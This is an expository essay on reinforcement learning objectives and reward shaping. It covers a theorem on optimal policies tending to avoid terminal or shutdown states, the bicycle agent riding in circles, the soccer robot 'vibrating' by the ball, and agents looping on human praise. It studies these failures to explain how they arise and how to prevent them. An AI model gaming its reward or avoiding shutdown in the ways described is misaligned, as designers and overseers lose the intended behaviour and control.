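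The theorem compares two sets of cycles. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and that any other cycle that could be optimal shares no states with either set. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states make a cycle in the larger set optimal as make one in the smaller set optimal. "Most" reward functions, in the paper, means most of these rearrangements. A corollary is that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent can stay put, provided it could stay in other states instead.

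Suppose an agent can reach one terminal state and nine other states where it can stay as long as it likes, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The best plan is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there, since a longer cycle would only average several of the rewards. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the terminal state is best one time in ten. Similarly, if we take a single reward function with ten different values and shuffle them among the states in every possible way, the terminal state gets the highest reward in a tenth of the shuffles.

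Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man. A player who moves straight into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of cycles. Average-optimal policies therefore avoid dying immediately for most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's score. The argument doesn't depend on the ending being bad, so it also applies to a finish line.

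The one-in-ten figure assumes that the terminal state is like any other state, with its own reward that the agent collects forever. Designers seldom treat it that way. In episodic tasks, they usually fix its reward at zero. If the other nine rewards are each equally likely to be positive or negative, a terminal state worth zero is best only when all nine are negative, which happens one time in 512. If all nine are certain to be negative, the terminal state is always best.

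The theorem also assumes a finite decision process, rewards that depend only on the state, and an exactly optimal policy. It covers only where the agent ends up, so a robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still pass through the middle on its way elsewhere.

An obvious objection is that nobody trains agents on shuffled rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that rearranged values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. For example, it isn't mere luck that someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Thorstad also describes a modified environment, "Dreamland", in which a large network of harmless states replaces the shutdown state. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave. Under the theorem, shuffled rewards now tend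 to favour entering Dreamland. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless; if not, counting states was a poor guide to their behaviour.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some arrangements are more likely than others, but reply that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. They also accept that learned policies are rarely optimal, but note that the field is trying to bring them closer to optimality and expect their main conclusions to carry over. They do not prove that the conclusions will carry over, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

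I think Thorstad's objection is decisive when the reward function is known, because we can compare the cycles' average rewards directly, and a thousand copies of a poor loop are no better than one. The number of cycles is more useful while some of the rewards are still accidental, because each additional cycle is another chance for a reward nobody considered to beat an ending worth zero.

### The case against the discount factor

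The strongest advocates of average reward have in mind tasks with no final step. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) considers jobs such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. These jobs also have no natural discount factor, so someone has to choose one.

Their main argument concerns agents that can't store a separate action for every state. Such agents use function approximation, for example a neural network, which makes them treat similar states similarly. One policy can be the best in every state if the agent has a full table of actions, but with function approximation, improving the policy in one state may make it worse in another. Each of two policies can then have the higher discounted value in some states. Ranking them requires a single score, which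 the discounted values alone don't provide.

A designer could average the values over states, but would have to choose each state's weight. Naik and colleagues object to counting only the starting state, because an agent that runs indefinitely may never return to it. If each state's weight is the share of time the agent spends there, the resulting score is the average reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the four positions on the junction's loop have values of about 2.12, 2.36, 2.62 and 2.91. Their mean is 2.5, ten times the loop's average reward of 0.25. Changing γ rescales every policy's score by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

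Ordinary discounted algorithms don't necessarily maximise average reward. They choose the action that looks best from the current state, and γ still affects that choice, as it does for the robot with the printer. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should optimise average reward directly.

Dewanto and Gallagher add that researchers often train an agent on discounted reward and then judge it by its undiscounted total per episode. When episodes have a fixed length, that total is closer to average reward than to discounted reward. They also acknowledge that discounting has advantages. Its theory holds whatever the structure of the environment, its basic algorithms reliably converge, and its estimates are less noisy. When rewards are rare, a discount factor below the critical value can even improve learning, because the errors it avoids may outweigh the ones it introduces.

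Discounting can also create loops that are not optimal under any objective. Schneckenreither describes a grid of four cells in which reaching the goal pays 10 and sends the agent to a random cell. Every other move pays a random amount between 0 and 8, less 1 for bumping into a wall. The best policy averages 7 per step, so at γ = 0.99 the learner's estimates have to rise from zero to around 700. The estimates for frequently visited cells often rise sooner, which makes those cells look better and attracts still more visits. The learner can end up moving back and forth between two cells, earning about 4 per step. Schneckenreither estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it, so the remaining estimates need to rise much less. The resulting algorithm found the optimal policy on all three test problems, which is encouraging, though three problems are a small sample.

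Outside finite decision processes, the limit that defines average reward may not exist. Hutter gives the example of rewards that come in alternating runs of ones and zeros, with each run twice as long as the last, so the average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Hutter also proves that if the average and the suitably scaled discounted value of the distant future both converge, they must be equal. This holds for any environment and for a very wide range of discounting schemes. The dispute between average and discounted reward is therefore mostly about what an agent should do before the distant future arrives, and about which objective is easier to learn from.

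### Does a restart answer the charge?

In a continuing task where nothing happens by chance, every policy ends in a cycle and average reward picks the best one, so its reputation for favouring loops is hardly a criticism there. The criticism applies when the goal ends the task, but the undiscounted sum then favours the loop at the junction just as strongly, and so does any discount factor above 0.972. Discounting also has a middle range of factors in which the agent is impatient enough to prefer the goal, and average reward has no such range.

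Dewanto and Gallagher address this by modelling the restart that follows each episode in training. If the goal gives the only reward, the best cycle is then the fastest route to the goal, because it has the highest reward per step. On two episodic tasks, an average-reward learner with restarts reached the same performance as a learner that maximised the total reward per episode, and did so sooner.

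Their conversion assumes, however, that every policy eventually ends the episode. An agent that can circle forever violates that assumption, so the equivalence fails in exactly the cases where loops are a danger. At the junction, adding a restart changes the optimal policy from looping to reaching the goal. The designer wants that result, but the restart achieves it by changing the agent's task. Naik and colleagues don't propose adding a restart. They accept the plain sum of rewards as the natural objective for episodic tasks, although they think many tasks with very long episodes are really continuing tasks.

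With a restart, the agent goes to the goal whenever the goal's reward divided by the length of the route is greater than the loop's reward per step. A reward of 10 beats the loop's 0.25 per step only if the goal is fewer than 40 steps away. At 60 steps, it earns about 0.17 per step, so the agent loops instead. Any goal reward above 15 would be enough at that distance, whereas no finite reward is enough when the agent maximises an undiscounted sum and the goal ends the episode.

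An agent with a visible time limit has an incentive to run extra laps before finishing. The restart also removes this incentive, because every lap now postpones the next trip to the goal. The designer still has to make sure that restarting benefits the agent only after success, since some agents learn to die in order to start again.

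## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem on safe shaping rewards

The loop at the junction was there from the start, but designers often create such loops by adding rewards meant to help the agent learn. If the only reward comes at a distant goal, an agent that begins by acting at random may never find it. A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress along the way. The idea comes from animal training, and *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) illustrates it with a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

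A trainer can stop rewarding the dog for going to the closet once it has learned what to do, but a shaping reward usually stays in place for as long as the program is learning. The program may find a way to keep collecting it.

### The bicycle

In the best-known case, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv (1998), *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the first stage, in which the agent only had to stay upright. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's angle of lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over, after which the bicycle went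 back to the same starting point.

In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Across 40 agents, an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

In the second stage, the agent had to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used a learning method called Sarsa(λ), which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. After every step, it compares that estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next action, then corrects the first estimate by part of the difference. The λ sets how far back the correction reaches through recent actions.

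They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and that its reward function rewarded this.

In a simplified version of the reward, the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away, so it earns 40. A lap with a radius of 50 metres earns 100, but both circles earn about 0.32 per metre ridden. Riding straight at the goal earns 1 per metre, but only until the agent arrives. If it starts 500 metres away, circling earns more than the straight ride after about 1.6 kilometres, plus the distance needed to match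 the reward for reaching the goal.

Under this simplified reward, riding a long way towards the goal, turning round and riding back would earn almost 0.5 per metre, which is more than circling earns. If the real reward was similar, the agent probably settled on circles because they were easier to learn. For an agent that can already balance, holding a steady turn is a much smaller step than making two tight ones.

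Later accounts change details that affect the explanation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the bicycle as circling the goal instead of the starting point. In Parr's version, the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. The agent would receive a balancing reward on every step wherever the bicycle went, so the reward itself would not favor any particular route.

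Randløv and Alstrøm attributed the circling to the lack of a penalty for riding away from the goal, so the fix is to take away reward when the agent does so. As with the dishwasher robot, the loss has to be at least as large as the gain. If the agent gains 1 for every metre it gets closer and loses 1 for every metre it gets further away, every lap adds up to zero, whatever its shape.

### The soccer robot

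*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a second case, in which designers rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball. According to Parr, the robot "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. Murphy describes the robot as switching between two states, touching the ball and not touching it. It gets a reward for entering the first state and loses nothing for returning to the second, so the two steps form a positive cycle.

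*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) measured something similar in simulated soccer. Its baseline striker earned small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far out. It ended up standing on the ball and scored an average of 1.7 goals, against 74 for a striker that had to reach a minimum level of performance. Standing on the ball was not the best policy. The team was losing, which cost both strikers some reward at every step, and the baseline's average reward was −0.3. The second striker couldn't reach that minimum on the small rewards alone, so it kept searching until it found the reward for scoring.

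### The theorem

Ng and colleagues asked which shaping rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer starts from a potential function, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The designer can choose any numbers, but they usually express how promising each state looks. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

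The proof, which Klassen sets out, uses the optimal action value Q*(s, a). This is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the value into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

R is the original reward for the step, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

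1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The left side becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).
2. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can go inside the maximum, because it is the same for every action a′. This gives Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
3. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) turns the equation into Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].
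4. This is the Bellman equation for the problem with shaping. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal action value in the shaped problem.
5. In any given state, Q̂ differs from Q* by Φ(s), which is the same for every action. The action with the highest value is therefore the same in both problems.

The same argument, without the maximum, works for any fixed policy, so shaping lowers every policy's value from state s by exactly Φ(s). A policy whose value is 1 below the best in the shaped problem is therefore also 1 below the best in the original. This is useful because learned policies are rarely optimal.

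Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the rewards makes the agent's best policy worse in some problem. The only exception is multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

Suppose rewards are undiscounted and there are two routes from A to B, with the shaping reward adding 3 along one and 5 along the other. If the original rewards favour the first route by 1, the shaped agent takes the second, which is worse under the original rewards. To be safe whatever the original rewards are, shaping has to add the same total along every route between the same two states. The designer can then define the potential of each state as the total shaping reward collected on the way there from the start. The shaping reward for a single step is the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one.

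The converse establishes only that every other shaping reward fails in some problem, so such a reward may still be harmless in a particular one. If the reward for touching the ball had been tiny compared with the reward for a goal, and the match short, the soccer robot might have done better by scoring. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the designer would have to fit such a reward to the environment's particular transition probabilities. Potential-based shaping requires no knowledge of them.

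### What a lap earns

Klassen gives the example of a bicycle on a short track, where every step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can ride forward and back indefinitely and gain 1 every two steps. If the designer instead gives the positions along the track potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives −4. The round trip then totals −2, the same as before shaping.

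Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle cancel, because the agent gains and loses the potential of each state once. This is the loop-neutral condition from the opening section. With discounting, the cancellation happens between one step and the next. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step subtracts Φ(s₁) with a weight of γ. Over N steps, only the two ends remain:

total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

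For a lap of L steps that starts and ends at s, the discounted shaping reward adds up to (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), a small loss if Φ(s) is positive and a small gain if it is negative. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping, which is true when looping is compared with the agent's other options. An agent that loops forever collects (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) on every lap, with weights 1, γᴸ, γ²ᴸ and so on, for a total of −Φ(s). An agent that goes to a goal with a potential of zero also collects −Φ(s). Every complete course of action from s gets the same total, so the shaping gives the agent no reason to loop, even when a single lap gains a little.

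### Two ways to get the discount wrong

Parr remarks that people sometimes leave out the discount in practice and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10, and then back. The plain differences are +10 and −10, but the second comes a step later and is discounted to −9, so the round trip is worth +1. Repeated forever, it is worth about 5.3. The correct form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), gives +9 and then −10, which is also discounted to −9, so the total is zero.

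The plain difference in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), equals the correct shaping reward plus a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′). An agent trained with it therefore receives, at every step, an extra fraction of the potential of the state it reaches. This fraction is a tenth at γ = 0.9 and a hundredth at γ = 0.99, so the mistake often does no visible harm. The harm depends on whether the agent can collect more from these bonuses than from the goal.

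The opposite mistake is to put γ = 0.99 in the shaping reward and then train the agent to maximise an undiscounted sum. Designers commonly use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. An agent standing still at a potential of −10 then receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. Discounted at 0.99, these rewards total 10, the same shaping total as for any other behaviour. Without discounting, they reach 100 after a thousand steps and keep growing. The reward for standing still also increases with distance from the goal, so an agent at −50 receives 0.5 per step.

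With positive potentials, the second mistake instead penalizes every step, most heavily in the most promising states. The plain difference is wrong under discounting but correct for an undiscounted sum or average reward.

### What happens at the end

The sum over N steps leaves one term that depends on what the agent does, γᴺΦ(s_N), where s_N is the episode's final state. This term approaches zero in a discounted run that never ends, but it remains when an episode stops and can change which policy is best.

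Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. The designer has assigned them potentials of 1,000 and 10. If the starting state has a potential of 0, shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

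Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. That doesn't work, because the states just before the two endings can have different potentials, and the agent then keeps the difference. What works is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero and give the shaping reward as usual. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. On Klassen's track, an agent that has climbed from 0 to 9 would lose 9 on reaching the goal, and the shaping rewards for the whole ride would add up to zero. Without discounting, any potential shared by all terminal states would also work, but with discounting, a positive one would favour endings that come sooner.

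The rule also applies when an episode ends because time runs out. The agent's final state then counts as terminal, so its potential must be zero at that point, even if the same state keeps its ordinary potential in other episodes. This assumes that the learner treats the cut-off as a real ending. When the time limit is only a convenience, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learner add an estimate of the later rewards. In that case, the episode has not ended for the purposes of the theorem, and the final state should keep its ordinary potential.

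For undiscounted problems, Klassen lists another assumption of the theorem, that every policy eventually reaches the terminal state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 5, the state next to it has a potential of 9, and waiting there carries no penalty. An agent that starts at a potential of 0 has collected 9 in shaping rewards by the time it reaches that state. The final step would add 5 but take back the 9, so the agent does better by waiting next to the goal forever. Discounting prevents this, because with γ = 0.99 an agent waiting at a potential of 9 loses 0.09 per step, which adds up to the same 9 after discounting. Without discounting, using minus the distance to the goal as the potential avoids the problem, since the goal then has the highest potential.

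### Adding a constant to every reward

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), the shaping reward for each step is exactly c. In a task that never ends, adding the constant therefore doesn't change which policy is optimal.

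In an episodic task, potential-based shaping needs the terminal state to have a potential of zero. For a penalty of 0.3 per step to fit this form with γ = 0.99, all other states must have a potential of 30, and the step into the goal must carry a penalty of 30, equal to the discounted total of the step penalty continued forever. An ordinary step penalty omits this final penalty, so it can change the best policy, which potential-based shaping is designed never to do. It can make the agent at the junction go to the goal, but it can also make a learner throw itself into a pit.

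Müller and Kudenko use constant shifts for a different purpose, to help a learner notice progress. A learner starts with an estimate of each action's value. If the first reward makes a good action look worse than that estimate, the learner tries other actions. Müller and Kudenko choose the constant so that steps to a higher potential raise the estimate and other steps lower it. In a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only the learners with a constant chosen this way found the best policy within 250,000 steps.

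The results were mixed when every step instead gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of zero, the matching shift lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 20. The last step of an episode then earns an extra reward of 20, even if the episode ends only because time runs out. Some learners got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off, while the others found the goal quickly. The optimal policy was the same throughout, so getting stuck was a failure of learning, and Müller and Kudenko expect that enough random exploration would eventually have corrected it.

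They also show that correct shaping rewards can have the wrong sign on small steps. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.1 earns a negative shaping reward. With a potential of −10, a step that lowers it by less than about 0.1 earns a positive one. The theorem guarantees that later rewards make up for this, but a learner that has taken only a few steps has not received them yet.

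### A head start

Wiewiora proves that, for learners that store a separate estimate for every state and action, potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, a learner that receives the shaping rewards and one that starts with these higher or lower estimates instead will change their estimates by the same amount.

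Both learners correct their estimates by the same amount after each step. The first learner's correction includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because that is part of its reward. The second learner's includes the same quantity because its estimates for the next and current states started higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s) respectively. If the two have made equal changes so far, the next change is also equal, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the usual rules for choosing actions give both learners the same behaviour.

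Shaping of this kind is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overrides it. The best guess is the state's true optimal value. Klassen notes that with this choice, every state has an optimal value of zero in the shaped problem, which leaves very little to learn. Ng and colleagues approximated the optimal value in a grid world where moves succeed 80% of the time, using the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. The state recorded which flags the agent already had, so the agent couldn't collect the same one twice.

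A bad guess can make learning much slower, even though it doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. For small problems, he suggests setting the initial estimates directly instead of changing the rewards.

Some attempts to extend this guarantee have failed to preserve it. A 2015 method let a person reward actions however they liked. The agent learned to turn this advice into a potential for each combination of state and action. Starting the potential at zero was supposed to keep the best policy unchanged, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified a mistake in the proof. The potential doesn't stay at zero, and because it differs between actions,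 it can change which action looks best. The original experiments didn't reveal the problem because they used only good advice. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster. Their alternative lets the advice influence the agent's choice of actions directly, and gradually reduces that influence to zero.

### Loops that the original reward pays for

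Shaping rewards that satisfy the theorem leave the original problem's best policy unchanged, even when the designer doesn't want that policy. At the junction, with γ = 0.99, going to the goal is worth 9.51 and looping forever is worth 24.62. If the designer gives the junction a potential of 5 and the goal a potential of zero, both values fall by 5, to 4.51 and 19.62. Any other potential for the junction also shifts both values equally, and the potentials along the two roads cancel, so the loop stays ahead by 15.11.

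Shaping could still affect what a learner does in practice. High potentials along the way to the goal might lead it there first, and it might keep going there for a long time before discovering that the loop earns more reward. But a better learner, or the same one with more training, would end up looping.

Designers have since used potential differences to reward progress in language and vision models and to add curiosity bonuses, and the same limit applies there. Müller and Kudenko write that in goal-directed tasks, the incentive to finish has to come from the original reward because potential-based shaping cannot create it. The soccer robot therefore needs a reward for scoring, in its original reward, that is larger than anything it can earn by staying on the ball.

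## Human trainers whose praise made agents avoid the goal

A designer can check a shaping formula for positive cycles before training begins. This is harder when the reward comes from a person who watches the agent and presses one key for praise and another for punishment, because that person reacts to each move as it happens and has no reason to add up the reward for a whole lap. In 2012, Knox and Stone studied how much an agent trained this way should discount future reward, and they later extended the work in a longer article. They varied both the discount factor and what happened at the goal, so their results are the most direct test of the calculations at the junction.

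Knox and Stone's agents learned from trainers' key presses, each worth 1 or −1, using a method called TAMER. It builds a model that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state. Because people take a moment to react, it credits each key press to actions the agent took slightly earlier. The original TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which amounts to using a discount factor (γ) of 0. Knox and Stone kept the reward model but also let agents plan ahead with higher discount factors.

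Knox and Stone had noticed that designers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a program supplied the reward, but often did when a person supplied it. Earlier projects with human trainers had used 0, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One had used 0.99, but its agent took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away had a weight of only about 0.13. Knox and Stone suspected that higher values failed because people are generous with praise.

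### How praise creates a loop

Knox and Stone reviewed 46 people who had trained agents in earlier studies, 27 on Tetris and 19 on a driving task. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment. In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers praised more often than they punished during the first quarter of the session, when agents usually perform worst.

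Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and −0.5 for every step away from it. An agent one step from the goal can finish for a reward of 1. It can also step back and then forward again, for a net 0.5 every two steps. Doing that forever is worth

(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

This comes to 0.39 at γ = 0.7, 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 24.6 at γ = 0.99. When γ is above about 0.82, the agent does better by walking almost to the goal and pacing back and forth in front of it than by finishing. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to press the reward key 25 times as the agent arrived to make finishing worthwhile, and without discounting, no number of presses would be enough.

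The trainer in this example has made no obvious mistake. They praise every correct step and punish every wrong one, so someone watching would know exactly what the agent should do.

### Mountain car

The first experiment used mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must build up speed by driving back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Knox and Stone took reward models from the 19 people who had trained agents on this task at a discount factor (γ) of 0. They kept each model fixed and used it to train new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top.

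At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance, with the car using all 400 steps in every one of the last 500 episodes. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. The agents performed worse at the task at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, yet with every model they collected more predicted human reward per episode. Knox and Stone watched agents trained at γ = 1 on five of the models, and each repeated roughly the same circuit of states until time ran out.

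These agents had done well at first, for longer with some reward models than with others. Their performance then quickly fell to the minimum as learning settled into a loop. Someone who stopped training early could have concluded that γ = 1 worked.

One clear weakness of the experiment is that the trainers had worked with agents that maximized only immediate reward, and might have pressed the keys differently for agents that planned ahead. To find out, Knox and Stone needed people to train agents already using the higher discount factors.

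### Live trainers in a maze

They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to teach a simulated robot frog to find water as fast as possible. The maze had 30 states, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Each step lasted about 0.8 seconds. Training stopped once the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

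The agent knew the layout of the maze and recalculated the value of every state about 40 times per step. This made its actions almost optimal for the reward model the trainer had created so far, so failures were unlikely to come from poor planning.

Knox and Stone assigned participants at random to one of five discount factors. After exclusions, there were 10 trainers at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The paper shows the success rates only as a bar chart, but its group sizes and significance tests fit the following numbers of agents that reached the goal all five times:

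| γ | Full successes | Test against γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 | p = 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 | p = 0.0325 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 | p = 0.0006 |

The groups are small, but the difference between the two extremes is too large to put down to chance.

Within each group, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any of the agents that did. This makes sense if praise made the maze too rewarding to leave, rather than only signaling that an agent was doing well.

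Some trainers seem to have worked this out. At γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than punishment, while at γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the agent hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

Because the maze had a limited number of states, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's reward model for positive cycles. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. A summary near the start of the same article gives 86.6%, which doesn't match that count. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) gives 66.7%, but elsewhere that figure is the share of trainers who gave more praise than punishment. Half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive cycle. All seven models without one came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of praise per unit of punishment.

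### Sending the agent back to the start

An agent that finishes an episodic task receives no further praise. Knox and Stone considered making every reward negative, which would remove the positive cycles. They rejected this because a task can also end badly, and the trainer could no longer teach the agent to avoid a bad ending. Instead, they made the task continuing. The agent went back to the start when it reached the water, and later praise still counted towards the value of reaching the water.

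Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this change, using 20 to 23 trainers per group. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal all five times, the highest rate of any group. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did, and at γ = 1, 12 of 23 did. The groups below γ = 1 did not differ significantly from each other, and the difference between 0.99 and 1 was only marginally significant (p = 0.0574). Knox and Stone had expected γ = 1 to do badly because total reward can be infinite in a task that never ends.

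The link between praise and failure also disappeared. At γ = 0.9 and below, the more successful agents had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment, as one would expect.

Since all the discount factors below 1 worked about equally well, Knox and Stone looked for another reason to prefer a high one. They took the agents that had learned to reach the goal and started them from ten places off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten within 100 steps. Agents with lower discount factors succeeded less often, though they may also have had less experience of those places.

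They then blocked the best route two cells below the goal, without moving the goal. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 found another route. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, and none did below γ = 0.9. An agent at γ = 0 has learned only which action the trainer liked in each place, which is little help when a wall blocks that action. An agent that plans ahead can use the reward it expects near the goal to find a new route. Still, ten of the agents at γ = 0.99 failed, so they had learned only part of what the trainer wanted.

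### Local updates and a pit

An agent can recalculate the value of every state many times per step when there are only 30, but not in a large environment. Most practical algorithms therefore mainly update the values of states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested this approach on a continuing task with a discount factor of 0.99. Their planner simulated 40-step paths from the agent's current position and updated the values of the states along them.

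The median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. The agent started with a value of zero for every state, so praise made the places it had visited look better than those it hadn't. It therefore stayed close to familiar places and updated their values still more. The trainer couldn't praise it for moves near the goal because it never went there. The learner in Schneckenreither's four-cell grid got stuck in much the same way.

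With this planner, the continuing version did not do significantly better than the episodic one, though its agents may have kept to what they had learned more reliably. Among agents that completed the shortest route early, 7 of 9 in the episodic version later relapsed into slower behaviour, compared with 4 of 11 in the continuing version. With so few agents, this difference was only marginally significant.

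The mountain car comparison is cleaner because Knox and Stone used the same 19 reward models for both versions. The continuing version did better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per episode at γ = 0.3 and 153 at γ = 0.99. But its performance still got worse as γ rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9. This learner also updated values mainly for states it had visited, so the restart reduced the damage from generous praise without removing it.

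The last study added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was. Falling in ended the episode in the episodic version and sent the agent back to the start in the continuing version. With this layout, a trainer who only punished would probably teach an episodic agent to jump into the pit, for the same reason that step costs can reward early failure. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two versions and one of the two planners, with γ = 0.99 throughout.

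The planner that updated every state did best in the continuing version, as before, but in the episodic version the planner with local updates outperformed it. Knox and Stone suspect that the planner with local updates was less able to find the positive cycles its trainers had created. Improving the planner without fixing the objective would therefore have made the agent worse at its task.

They recommend that an agent learning from human reward either use a low discount factor or treat its task as continuing. For practical use, they favour the low discount factor, because the trouble with local updates is hard to avoid in large environments.

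### Praise as a message

Knox and Stone mostly took people's feedback as given and asked which objective suited it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked what people mean by their feedback. Teachers might treat reward as an incentive and expect the learner to collect as much as it can, or they might use it to tell the learner whether an action was right. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for walking towards the house might conclude that walking towards the house earns biscuits, or that its owner wants it to go inside.

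Positive cycles can show whether a teacher is thinking in terms of incentives or sending messages, because only a teacher who thinks in terms of incentives has reason to avoid them.

Participants taught virtual dogs to cross a three-by-three grid, following a four-step path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, each participant watched 24 dogs make one move each and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Ho and colleagues also asked participants whether a dog would like certain combinations of responses, such as two scoldings followed by three praises. This let them identify cycles that the participants themselves thought a dog would enjoy.

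Of 39 participants, 36 created at least one such cycle. In one cycle, the dog took three steps along the path, then went through the garden and back to the start. It received praise on the path, punishment in the garden and more praise for leaving the garden. On average, this six-step lap earned 1.20, on a scale where the highest reward for a single move was 1.

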